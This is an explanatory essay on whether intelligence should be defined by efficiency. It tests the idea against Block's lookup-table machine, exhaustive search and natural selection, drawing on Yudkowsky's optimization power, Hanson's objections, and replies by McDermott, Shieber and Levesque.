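# Lookup tables, exhaustive search and natural selection as tests of efficiency-based definitions of intelligence

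## What does it mean to measure intelligence by efficiency?

Most definitions of intelligence concern what a system can do, such as solve problems or reach its goals in unfamiliar surroundings. Some researchers also consider the resources it uses. For them, a system is more intelligent the more it achieves with a given amount of time, memory, energy, data or number of attempts. Steve Omohundro (2011), in *What is intelligence?*, defines intelligence as "the ability to solve problems using limited resources". He includes the limit because many tasks that seem to call for intelligence become easy with unlimited computation.

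Three cases test this idea. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in a store of ready-made ones. An exhaustive search finds the best solution to a problem by trying every candidate. Natural selection, in which organisms with useful inherited traits leave more offspring, produced eyes, wings and brains over billions of years of trial and error.

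Lookup tables, exhaustive search and natural selection can all perform extremely well, but they use enormous resources, and many people refuse to call any of them highly intelligent. If intelligence is efficiency, those people are right, because the three use so much to achieve what they do. Judging that explanation requires defining both what a system achieves and what it uses, so that the two can be compared.

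### Optimization power

The most explicit attempt at a measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, who developed it in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *Optimization* (2008) he starts from a Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange the car's atoms, only a vanishing fraction would make a vehicle of any kind, and most of the possible vehicles would be worse than the Corolla. Whoever designs one has therefore hit a tiny target in a huge space of possibilities. Optimization power is a number for how tiny the target was:

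optimization power = log₂(N / n)

N is the number of possible outcomes, and n is the number of outcomes at least as good as the one the process reached, including that one. The result is in bits.

Suppose a process picks one design out of 1,048,576 and no other design is as good. Then N/n is 1,048,576, or 2^20, so the process has exerted 20 bits. This gives Yudkowsky's rule of thumb that hitting a one-in-a-million target takes 20 bits. If 1,023 other designs were just as good or better, n would be 1,024 and the process would have exerted only 10 bits. A process that picks the worst design scores zero, since every design is at least as good as that one. Each extra bit halves the target, so the logarithm keeps the numbers manageable even when the target is tiny. Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more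 than a trillion tries to match a play by Shakespeare.

The formula requires a preference ordering, a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, because improbability alone is no evidence that a process was aiming at an outcome. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, but it amounts to 30 bits of optimization only if some process was trying to produce exactly that sequence. An observer can always invent a goal after the fact, for example by claiming that a lottery was aiming for the six numbers drawn. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky requires a supposed goal to help with prediction. Describing a system by its goal and its power should make the description of its later behaviour shorter than it would otherwise be. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, easily meets this requirement, because an onlooker who could not guess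 its next move could still predict that it would win.

Calculating optimization power also requires a measure, which is a rule for how much each outcome counts. If the outcomes form a finite list, the obvious rule is to count them. Most real outcomes don't form a list, and then the choice of rule changes the answer. Suppose a workshop makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, where smaller is better, and it produces a cube with a side of half a metre. If all side lengths count equally, half of the possible cubes are at least as good, and the workshop has exerted 1 bit of optimization power. If all volumes count equally, only an eighth are at least as good, because a half-metre cube has an eighth of the volume of a one-metre cube, and the workshop has exerted 3 bits. A commenter on one of the 2008 posts asked Yudkowsky how he would choose the measure, but there is no general way to choose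 between such rules. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and offers it as an ideal for practical measures to approximate.

Even an exact figure does not measure difficulty. Another commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), whom Yudkowsky addresses as Toby, compared two tasks. The first is to output ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million digits that play as a pleasant song when read as a music file. Success counts as fewer bits because vastly more strings qualify, yet this task is hard, while a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks trivial because a human sees the short program at once, but it would be the harder task for a process that could only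 guess strings and be told whether each was right. He was content to let optimization power measure the rarity of the result and to build any notion of impressiveness on top of it.

### Dividing by the resources used

Money can also buy rare results. Commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson said it was unclear what distinguished the measure from wealth and power, which also help people reach unlikely goals. In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2011) gives the example of someone who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. The recipient can now achieve far more in far more settings, but few people would say that the recipient has become smarter. The problem is worse for computation because, as a reader of *Optimization* noted, the best method is usually exhaustive search if one ignores time, resources and the number of candidates a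 method evaluates.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to divide optimization power by the resources used. He introduced it with a story about a senior AI researcher who had proposed measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky objected that these are resources a system uses, so they should count against its intelligence rather than toward it. He borrowed the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should think of lines of code as spent, not produced. Intelligence, in Yudkowsky's summary, "is efficient optimization", and on those grounds he called evolution stupid by human standards.

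Resource normalization means judging a system by what it achieves relative to the time, memory, energy, data or trials it uses. Its simplest form is division. In the next sentence of the same post, Yudkowsky suggested that one could instead ask how much "prior cognitive optimization" it takes to get the same result from the same resources or fewer. Readers can take that in two ways. If earlier design work counts as a resource used, a system that needed a lot of it deserves less credit. But the amount of design work may also show how hard it is to find such an efficient method, in which case needing a lot of it makes the system more remarkable. The second reading fits the wording better, and it also fits his later comment that he prefers to ask how easy it is to find an algorithm that can search a given space.

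His October posts added breadth to the definition, which became "efficient cross-domain optimization". A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither does the other's job, whereas a human who has watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue is similarly narrow, superb at chess and useless at anything else. A system can be efficient without being broad, or the reverse.

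Others had included the use of resources in definitions of intelligence before Yudkowsky did. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions, and several of those from AI researchers mention resources or time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called intelligence "the ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". His definition requires the best possible use of resources but does not include a ratio. The computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, defined intelligence as "the power to rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks to observers, beforehand, like an immense search space. The word "rapidly" accounts for time, and Yudkowsky would later measure the size of the search space in bits.

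Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and colleagues built at Stanford to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 ways of connecting the atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut these to 14,715,814, and knowledge of mass spectrometry and basic chemistry cut them to 1,074,648. Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data then left a single structure. Narrowing about 43 million candidates to one amounts to a little over 25 bits of optimization power, about 20 of which come from the last set of rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum observed that a blind search on 43 million processors could match the gain in speed. The Stanford team instead asked chemists how they solve such problems and wrote down the answers. Both methods reach the same molecule, so they have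 the same optimization power. An efficiency-based definition favours the program that used chemical knowledge, though this may change if the effort of collecting that knowledge is counted.

The AI researcher Pei Wang treats scarce resources as a condition of intelligence rather than as a quantity to divide performance by. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he requires an intelligent system to work with insufficient knowledge and resources. Its hardware is finite, and new goals with their own deadlines may arrive at any moment. He argues that once someone has an algorithm for a problem and enough computing power to run it, solving that problem takes only computation, and the word "intelligence" adds nothing. Yudkowsky would give a machine with abundant resources a low score, while Wang would say that the machine is not exercising intelligence at all on problems it already has the algorithms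 and computing power to solve.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson told Yudkowsky that even if one accepts bits as the unit of output, "dividing by the resources used" makes little sense. He proposed using a production function, a tool from economics, to describe a system's output on a task as a function of all its inputs and features. One can then calculate how much the output rises when one input increases slightly and the others stay fixed.

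A simple case supports his point. Suppose a process draws candidates at random and keeps the best one so far. After t trials, its best find typically ranks in about the top 1/t of all candidates, so it has exerted roughly log₂(t) bits. With 1,024 trials that is 10 bits, or about 0.01 bits per trial. With 1,048,576 trials it is 20 bits, or about 0.00002 bits per trial. The ratio therefore favors short runs, and it rates the process about five hundred times less intelligent in the longer run even though its method is the same. The production function avoids this problem because log₂(t) is a single curve that describes the process at every budget.

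In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky conceded most of this with an example. One mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic), and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, in the same domain and with the same goals. Both achieve the same number of bits per operation, but he guessed that the second was probably better designed. His guess makes sense because bits are logarithmic, so an 80-bit target is about a trillion times as small as a 40-bit target. A process that drew candidates at random would gain only one bit by doubling its trials, and would need about a trillion times as many trials to gain forty.

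Yudkowsky did not accept that production functions solved the problem, however, because a partial derivative also divides output by resources, only in small increments. His deeper objection was that division suits fungible resources, such as processor cycles, where any unit can replace any other. When a writer draws on a thousand memories to produce one essay, there is no obvious way to count either the input or the output. Economists use market prices to value such things, but in Yudkowsky's view this only leaves the valuation to someone else, who may be stupid. Prices also don't help measure the intelligence of a whole economy, since the economy sets them. The same problem arises inside a single machine. If it treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, an observer cannot tell whether memory is that valuable or the machine is bad at using its processor.

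Yudkowsky called the division "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources, and said that he was really ranking systems by how well they perform with the same resources. This equal-budget comparison is more modest and doesn't require computing a ratio. As an illustration, he said that human engineers would far outdo evolution if they had as much time and as many experiments. He added that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of systems have no ranking. For example, one program may win when both have a minute and lose when both have a year, or it may need half as much time as its rival but ten times the memory.

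An equal-budget comparison, however, depends on facts that a record of past performance may not contain. To compare the 40-bit mind with the 80-bit mind, we need to know what the first would do with two trillion operations. It might reach 41 bits, or 80, or it might have no way to use the extra computation. One of Yudkowsky's readers raised this point and suggested that the ability to use additional resources might itself be a dimension of intelligence. Yudkowsky later moved in Hanson's direction. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 announcement of a longer work, lists among its questions how to relate the curves of difficulty that evolution, human engineers and AI engineers each face, on the assumption that the curves differ.

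### Three answers

None of this settles whether the definition of intelligence should include resource use. People who agree on every fact about the lookup table, the exhaustive search and natural selection can still disagree about how intelligent each one is. They have three main positions to choose from.

One view is that efficiency matters to intelligence, so lookup tables, exhaustive search and natural selection rank low because they use so many resources for what they achieve. Yudkowsky and Omohundro hold versions of this view, under which a system can become more intelligent just by doing the same job with fewer resources.

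On the performance-only view, intelligence is what a system can achieve, regardless of what resources it uses or how it works. Legg and Hutter hold this view, defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Anyone who agrees with them must call a good enough lookup table intelligent.

Block himself holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, a view he named psychologism. If he is right, the resources a system uses are at most evidence of whether it is intelligent, and a lookup table that fitted on a fingernail would be no more intelligent than one the size of a galaxy.

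## What is Block's lookup table, and what did he use it to argue?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) described a machine that would respond sensibly to anything a person might type, but only by looking up ready-made replies. He wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and concluded that sensible behaviour, however reliable, does not guarantee intelligence.

### The view under attack

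The view Block argued against grew out of the Turing Test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Many readers took this to define a machine as intelligent if it passes the test.

Block first repairs the definition so that his argument will not depend on its obvious faults. One fault is that it relies on a judge, who may be too easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. A judge may also be too strict and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical. Block therefore drops the judge and assumes, for the sake of argument,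 that someone can define a "sensible" reply without relying on anyone's opinion of what is intelligent.

He also replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, because a paralysed person, or one who has decided to play dumb, may never reply sensibly but still has the capacity to. In the resulting definition, which Block calls the neo-Turing Test conception, intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks.

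Behaviourism is the view that having a mental state is just a matter of how one behaves or would behave. Behaviourism about intelligence is harder to refute than other forms. Philosophers had attacked behaviourist accounts of pain by imagining a perfect actor who shows every sign of pain and feels none. This argument doesn't seem to work for intelligence, because anyone who could fake intelligence perfectly would apparently have to be intelligent. Block's machine is meant to fake it perfectly without being intelligent.

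### How the machine works

English has a finite number of words, and a typist can type only so many of them in an hour, so the set of all typed conversations that fit into an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who pick out from this set every conversation in which one party's contributions make sense. Their standard can be generous enough to accept a nonsensical reply when the other party has just asked for nonsense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers will probably need to imagine a specific person with a specific history. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has asked her to answer silly questions at a teletype.

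When the judge types the first sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with these three sentences, chooses one and types its fourth sentence. It repeats this process until the hour is up.

The machine can seem to remember things because it matches the whole conversation, not just the latest remark. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) imagines a judge who says his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. When he does, the machine answers correctly because every stored conversation with that opening contains the right answer. A judge called Michio would get equally good answers from a different set of conversations.

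Block also describes a version that stores a tree. The programmers write one sensible reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark the judge might make next, and so on. For example, suppose the judge has ten possible remarks at each turn, each with five sensible replies, and the conversation lasts three rounds. The full list contains 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 conversations. The tree contains only 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies, one for each sequence of remarks the judge could have made so far. Block considers the tree no more intelligent than the list.

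To pass a real test, the machine's table must store the timing of each reply as well as its words, since McDermott points out that Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The tree version also gives the same replies whenever the judge makes the same remarks, and judges who compared notes might notice. Block thought that programmers could shrink the table with tricks like Weizenbaum's. McDermott objects that no one has made a realistic proposal for shrinking it much without serious research on how to represent knowledge and follow a conversation. He insists on the complete table because a program that made it much smaller would call for a different argument.

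Block extends the idea from conversation to behaviour in general. He imagines an intelligent Martian with eyes like movie cameras, which pass on a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such series are possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a response to each. A robot with this kind of table would act as sensibly as a person in every situation.

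### Earlier versions

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described such a machine before Block did, in the preface to their 1956 collection *Automata Studies*. The philosopher Jack Copeland quotes the preface in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper. Shannon and McCarthy noted that a machine could in principle store a response to every input it might ever receive, and look up each response in a "dictionary", taking past inputs into account. They thought that it would satisfy Turing's definition, as they understood it, without matching the usual idea of thinking. They also anticipated Block's conclusion, since they believed, as McDermott notes, that a definition of thinking must involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses".

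The same volume contains "Some Uneconomical Robots" by James Culbertson, who imagined networks of artificial nerve cells. In a passage reproduced by Ptak (2018), Culbertson argues that engineers could build a robot to meet any specification of inputs and outputs, given enough sufficiently small cells and enough time to assemble them. The robot could behave exactly like "John Jones or Henry Smith", or better, and such robots could solve problems ingeniously and compose symphonies. Culbertson's robots rest on the same idea as lookup tables, that a machine with unlimited parts can produce any behaviour, though they are not quite lookup tables themselves. He was interested in what his robots could do, whereas Shannon and McCarthy used their dictionary to question whether behaviour is enough for thought.

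Block sketched a version of the machine in his 1978 paper "Troubles with Functionalism" and made it the centre of an argument in his 1981 paper.

### The argument

The argument against the neo-Turing Test conception has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the conception is true, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever people type to it is intelligent.
2. A machine that looks up its replies in a complete store of sensible conversations is possible, and it would have this capacity.
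3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and the conception is false.

Suppose the programmers use a theory of Aunt Bertha's psychology to work out exactly what she would say at every point. The machine and the aunt would then give the same replies to the same remarks, including remarks that nobody ever makes. If only the aunt is intelligent, the difference must lie in how the two produce their replies, as psychologism holds.

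Nobody could build the full table, but Block says that the second premise requires only that the table be logically possible. The neo-Turing Test conception is a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. He also doesn't think it matters that the programmers must know in advance how long the test will last, since people have limits too and couldn't pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

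Copeland replies that Turing never offered a definition. Turing needed only the claim that whatever passes the test in the actual world thinks, and a machine that could exist only in a very different world doesn't refute that claim. This is a good defence of the test as a practical tool. It doesn't help those who define intelligence by what a system can achieve, as Legg and Hutter do, because a definition must also give the right answer about imaginary cases.

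Block means psychologism to be compatible with very different kinds of mind, though it may look like prejudice in favour of human brains. If humans traded with Martians, enjoyed their films and then discovered that Martian minds work on other principles, it would be crude chauvinism to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent. Block's argument denies that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour counts as intelligent, but it does not require all intelligent beings to produce their behaviour in the same way.

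### Two senses of "intelligent"

Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all. He sets aside the comparative sense, in which people call one student more intelligent than another and take for granted that both can think.

He illustrates the difference with a person who has a photographic memory and little other ability. If brilliant philosophers supplied the lines, this person could carry on a brilliant philosophical conversation. The performance would not show how clever the person was in the comparative sense. But someone who wants to seem clever, and realizes that memorizing lines will do it, is already thinking, whereas the lookup table has no such wants or beliefs.

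Efficiency-based definitions mainly concern the comparative sense of intelligence. A more compact table would score higher on them, but Block would still judge it unintelligent. Explaining his verdict by the table's inefficiency therefore requires a further premise, such as that no system below a certain level of efficiency thinks at all.

### Echoes and accidents

Block's first reason for the third premise is that all the intelligence the machine displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them had already thought of that pun for that exact conversation and put it on the list. Block denies that this reasoning rules out intelligence in every programmed machine. A machine that learns and solves problems on its own could come up with a pun none of its designers had imagined, and the credit would belong to the machine.

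Block compares the table to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black in one game and white in the other. Using a method he found in a comic book, Jones plays the first grandmaster's move against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first. The grandmasters are therefore playing each other, and Jones needs no skill at chess, though onlookers who don't know the method will take him for a genius. Block concludes that a performance is misleading evidence of intelligence to the extent that it merely echoes someone else's intelligence.

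Block argues in a footnote that the table would be unintelligent even if its replies didn't come from programmers. He imagines an identical machine that comes into existence by cosmic accident, and judges that it would be "just as unintelligent". In his view, both machines are unintelligent because their information processing is "of the most elementary sort". The programmers explain only how such a simple process comes to produce clever remarks. Nobody made the accidental machine, so Block's verdict can't rest on the labour of making the table.

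Block says the table lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. He suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and admits that he wishes he could say more. But he doesn't think his argument needs more, since people could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one to offer. That is a fair defence of the counterexample, but it leaves psychologism with little basis for judging a system whose processing is richer than a table's and poorer than a person's.

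Block also considers the possibility that human brains work by searching stored strings. He allows that he might then have to call his machine intelligent, since "intelligence" may refer to whatever it is that humans do. He regards the possibility as absurd, because it would mean that someone had long ago recorded both his arguments and his critics' replies and put them in the critics' brains.

### Is the fault in the machine's behaviour?

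In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005) criticizes Block's argument but agrees that the machine lacks intelligence. He attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, and argues that the example even supports a version of behaviourism. He sides with Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

This reply denies that the machine's lack of intelligence establishes psychologism. If the machine uses language differently from an intelligent speaker, that difference is enough to explain why it lacks intelligence, without reference to its internal workings. The reply works only if better programming could not remove the difference. Ignorance of current events would not be enough because, as Block points out, the programmers could imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years,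 or could keep updating the table. The reply is even harder to defend against his robot, whose table covers everything it does as well as everything it types.

### Could the table itself be intelligent?

McDermott attacks the third premise. He thinks people dismiss the machine because they picture a clerk leafing through a book. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, for example, liken it to someone who can find square roots only by looking them up and so does not fully understand what a square root is. McDermott answers that the table is the program and the lookup routine only runs it, so the proper comparison is between a person and the whole table.

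McDermott then considers where the table comes from. Suppose an actor secretly answers the judge in the character of Aunt Bertha. That is cheating, because the judge is talking to the actor. Now suppose a crowd of actors records a reply to every remark the judge might make next, and a machine plays back the one that fits. The actors could work two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually record replies for the entire hour before the test begins. McDermott finds no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors, so he disqualifies any table that people compose. He agrees with Block that such a table only passes on its makers' intelligence, but his argument leaves open what to think of a table with another origin.

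McDermott describes how Block's table could be produced from a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. He assumes that the program could model everything about her mind except perhaps conscious experience, and that it would have beliefs and intentions if she does. The program repeatedly reads a remark, updates its store of beliefs and replies. A compiler, which is a program that translates and rewrites other programs, could work out the reply to every possible first remark in advance and replace the calculation with that reply. It could then do the same for every second remark, every third, and so on to the end of the hour. The result is Block's table, a gigantic list of instructions to print a certain reply if the judge has made certain remarks. The store of beliefs has disappeared, and the name of Aunt Bertha's husband, Herb, which was a single entry in it, now appears in every branch where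 the judge asks for it.

Real compilers make small changes of this kind to speed up programs. None of the changes affects how the program behaves, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program would lose its beliefs. He concludes that nobody can rule out that the table is intelligent.

However, a property can disappear gradually even if no single step removes it. McDermott considers the worry that the compiler slowly replaces thinking with mere dispositions to say things. He replies that in an hour-long conversation with finitely many possible remarks, any statement about what Aunt Bertha believes is equivalent to a very long statement about what she would say. Block would not accept this, because he defends psychologism, on which what someone would say doesn't settle whether they think. He also doubts that a machine simulating a person's psychology must be thinking in the first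 place.

McDermott's proposal also conflicts with his own rule about actors. He calls the compiler's work mindless, but the compiler has to carry out the model's calculations for each branch to find the reply. If running the model involves thinking, as he assumes, a vast amount of thinking happens during compilation, and the table stores the results. The model would then be doing the job of the crowd of actors, and Block could still say that the finished machine only plays back what something else has thought.

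## Does counting resources rule out the lookup table?

McDermott argued that nobody can rule out an intelligent lookup table just by pointing to how it works. A simpler objection is that the table needs an enormous amount of storage. But it finds its replies in very few steps, so defining intelligence as efficiency doesn't clearly rule it out.

### The size of the table

Block estimates the size for an hour-long test. The psychologist George Miller had calculated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, and Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them are meaningful. An hour allows perhaps 100 such sentences. If each can be any of the 10^15, the number of possible conversations is

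(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so even with one conversation on each atom the list would fill 10^1420 universes.

The figure is rough because it includes conversations with senseless replies, which Block's programmers would leave out. It also omits conversations in which the judge types nonsense or a sentence of a different length, although the machine needs replies for those too.

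Storing the conversations as a tree saves a lot of space, since the tree branches only where the judge speaks. If the judge makes 50 of the 100 remarks and chooses each from 10^15 possibilities, the tree holds about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 replies. Even if the judge had only a thousand possible remarks at each turn, the tree would still hold 10^150 replies, because each of the judge's turns multiplies its size by a thousand.

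### Time against memory

By the end of the hour, the machine has followed only 50 branches of the tree, one for each of the judge's remarks. Even the full list is quick to search if it is sorted alphabetically. The machine can look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the conversation so far, and repeat. This way, it finds its place among 10^1500 entries in about 5,000 comparisons.

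The tree reproduces Aunt Bertha's replies, so both achieve the same optimization power. If one meaningful sentence in a million would be a sensible reply at any point in the conversation, each sensible reply represents about 20 bits of optimization power, and 50 replies represent about 1,000 bits. The tree takes 50 steps, so it achieves about 20 bits per step. The aunt's nerve cells exchange trillions of signals during the hour, so she achieves less than a billionth of a bit per signal.

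Counting memory reverses the result. Specifying one of 10^15 sentences takes about 50 bits, so the tree occupies 5 × 10^751 bits and achieves about 2 × 10^-749 bits of optimization per bit of memory. If the aunt's brain stores one bit in each of its roughly 10^14 synapses (the connections between nerve cells), she achieves 10^-11 bits per bit. Counting description length gives almost the same result as counting memory, because the machine is nearly all stored data apart from a tiny lookup program.

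An equal-budget comparison also depends on which resource is limited. If both had 10^14 bits of memory, the aunt would win easily, because the machine could store only about 2 × 10^12 replies, enough to answer one in 500 of the judge's possible opening remarks. If both had unlimited memory but only 50 steps, the machine would win. Yudkowsky thought he might have to accept a partial ordering, in which neither would rank above the other, because the aunt uses less memory and the machine takes fewer steps.

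### Averting the explosion

One reason to give memory more weight is that the table's need for it grows exponentially. Each further remark by the judge adds one step to the running time but multiplies the memory by 10^15. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whom Block quotes, held that the job of intelligence is to prevent exponential growth in the searching a task requires.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised this objection in 1978, when he responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in Cincinnati. He favoured amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to reply sensibly in a way that avoids the combinatorial explosion.

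Block replies that accepting this amendment means accepting psychologism, because the amendment sets a condition on the processing inside the machine. He is right, but this is a problem only for people who hold that intelligence depends on behaviour alone. Anyone who defines intelligence as efficiency already takes account of more than behaviour.

His main reply is a dilemma about the word "avert". If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, his machine may count as intelligent. The programmers could restrict the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, and have the machine imitate a person who gets bored, misreads questions or rambles. They could also store a modest number of conversations and fill the gaps between them with tricks like Weizenbaum's. If "avert" means using methods that never explode, however long the task, people may not count as intelligent, because human thinking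 may rely on methods that work only because everyday tasks are short and would explode on longer ones.

In *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, Shieber (2006) proposes a more careful amendment. He points out that the size of Block's machine grows exponentially, while its search stays quick. On his "compact conception", a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Block had called Dennett's amendment ad hoc. Shieber denies that his own is, because it effectively bans memorizing the replies, which is what makes people think the machine unintelligent. People also qualify more easily under his version, because a brain does not grow exponentially during a conversation, although a person's thinking might take exponentially more time on longer tasks.

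A graded measure also avoids the dilemma, because it has no pass mark. It can compare what each system needs for a conversation of a given length. For an hour, the tree needs 10^750 replies and a person needs one brain, even if that person's methods would lead to a combinatorial explosion in a conversation lasting a thousand years. A machine that combined stored replies with tricks would rank higher the more storage the tricks saved.

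But whether the table or a brain ranks as more efficient depends on the length of the conversation. If the judge makes a single remark, chosen from a thousand, a table needs only 1,000 replies, or about 50,000 bits. That is far less than a brain holds, so the table is more efficient for this task. Someone must decide which lengths matter, and any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary. A graded measure also doesn't support Block's verdict that the table has no thought at all, because it puts the table near the bottom of a scale that includes people.

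Block also predicts that anyone who amends the definition will face new counterexamples. He imagines a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in a person's body and calculates how the particles will move. It could work out everything the person would type. The resources it needs don't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, since each further second only requires solving the same equations again. Block thinks this machine would arguably not be intelligent, because it mimics someone doing philosophy by calculating the paths of particles. He has the same doubt about machines that simulate the person's neurons or use a psychological theory to simulate the person's mind.

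He admits that he has not fully argued for these verdicts. If they are correct, inefficiency cannot explain all of them. The particle simulator would use vastly more memory than a brain, but the psychological simulator might use no more than the person it imitates.

### How long could a real table keep talking?

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates the longest conversation a machine could get through on memory alone. He generously assumes that the machine can store one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10^-35 metres across, and that it occupies a sphere almost seven billion light years in radius. This gives it about 5 × 10^183 bits of storage.

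He then estimates that English carries about five bits of information per word. At 200 words a minute, speech carries about 17 bits a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of conversations that the machine must store, so the longest conversation it can handle, in bits, is the logarithm of its storage:

log₂(5 × 10^183) ≈ 610 bits ≈ 37 seconds of speech

A sphere with ten times the radius would add less than a second.

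A machine this large would also be useless in practice, because a signal would take billions of years to cross it. If a signal must reach the edge of the store and return before the test ends, the store's radius can be only about 13 light-seconds, and the limit on the test's length falls to 27 seconds. Some work in quantum gravity implies that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area instead of its volume, which reduces the limit to 18 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds. Shieber concludes that tests this short don't deserve to be called Turing Tests.

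The limits depend on how fast people talk. Block's judge and machine exchange only 100 sentences an hour, each chosen from 10^15 possible sentences. Shieber's largest store could hold every conversation of about twelve sentences, which would last seven minutes at that pace. The tree version could last about twice as long, still far short of an hour.

Shieber (2006) agrees with Block that a memorizing machine is logically possible, but argues that a Turing Test can still provide overwhelming statistical evidence against memorization. Suppose a system replies sensibly to more than three quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen sequences of remarks. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible sequences, the chance of this would be about one in 10^27. If the sequences are long enough, no physical store could hold replies to half of them, so the system must be producing its replies in some other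 way. This is a strong argument that the system isn't a lookup table, but a weaker one that it is intelligent, because Block's simulators don't rely on memorized replies either.

### Adding without a giant table

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) makes a similar point with a simpler task. He argues against John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which Searle follows a rule book to answer messages in Chinese that he doesn't understand. In Levesque's version, a person who doesn't know how to add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return the sum of each list.

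One book that would work, Book A, has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and eventually reaches a page with the answer. Levesque agrees with Searle that this person isn't adding. But Book A needs 10^200 entries, so it cannot exist. A partial copy would be no use, because if it held 10^20 answers, the chance of finding a random list in it would be one in 10^180.

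Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and four short procedures for combining them, which amount to adding the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque thinks that a person who learns Book B learns to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

He also describes two books between these extremes. Book D works with pairs of digits and uses a 100 × 100 table. Book C relies on a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. This takes 10^20 entries, which Levesque put at the limit of what anyone could build at the time. All four books give the same answers, and going from the largest to the smallest trades memory for time:

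| Book | Stored answers | Lookups to add one list |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^200 | 1 |
| C | 10^20 | at least 20 |
| D | 10,000 | 300 |
| B | 100 | 600 |

Levesque counts Books B, C and D as ways of adding, because each takes the numbers apart, looks up some simple sums and puts the results together. He says that someone who memorized the 10^20 answers in the device and could do nothing else would not know how to add. Book C uses the same stored answers, so the size of the table can't determine whether someone is adding. For Levesque, the main difference is that Books B, C and D, unlike Book A, would work for lists of any length with minor changes.

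Levesque then argues that a long conversation in Chinese is far more complex than adding twenty numbers, so no one could fake it with a lookup table either. This argument against tables is convincing. His further claim, that anyone who could use Searle's book would understand Chinese, is less secure. Everyone knows what a procedure for adding looks like and can check that Book B contains one, but Levesque admits that at present we can only describe vaguely what a book for Chinese would contain.

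### Polynomial and exponential growth

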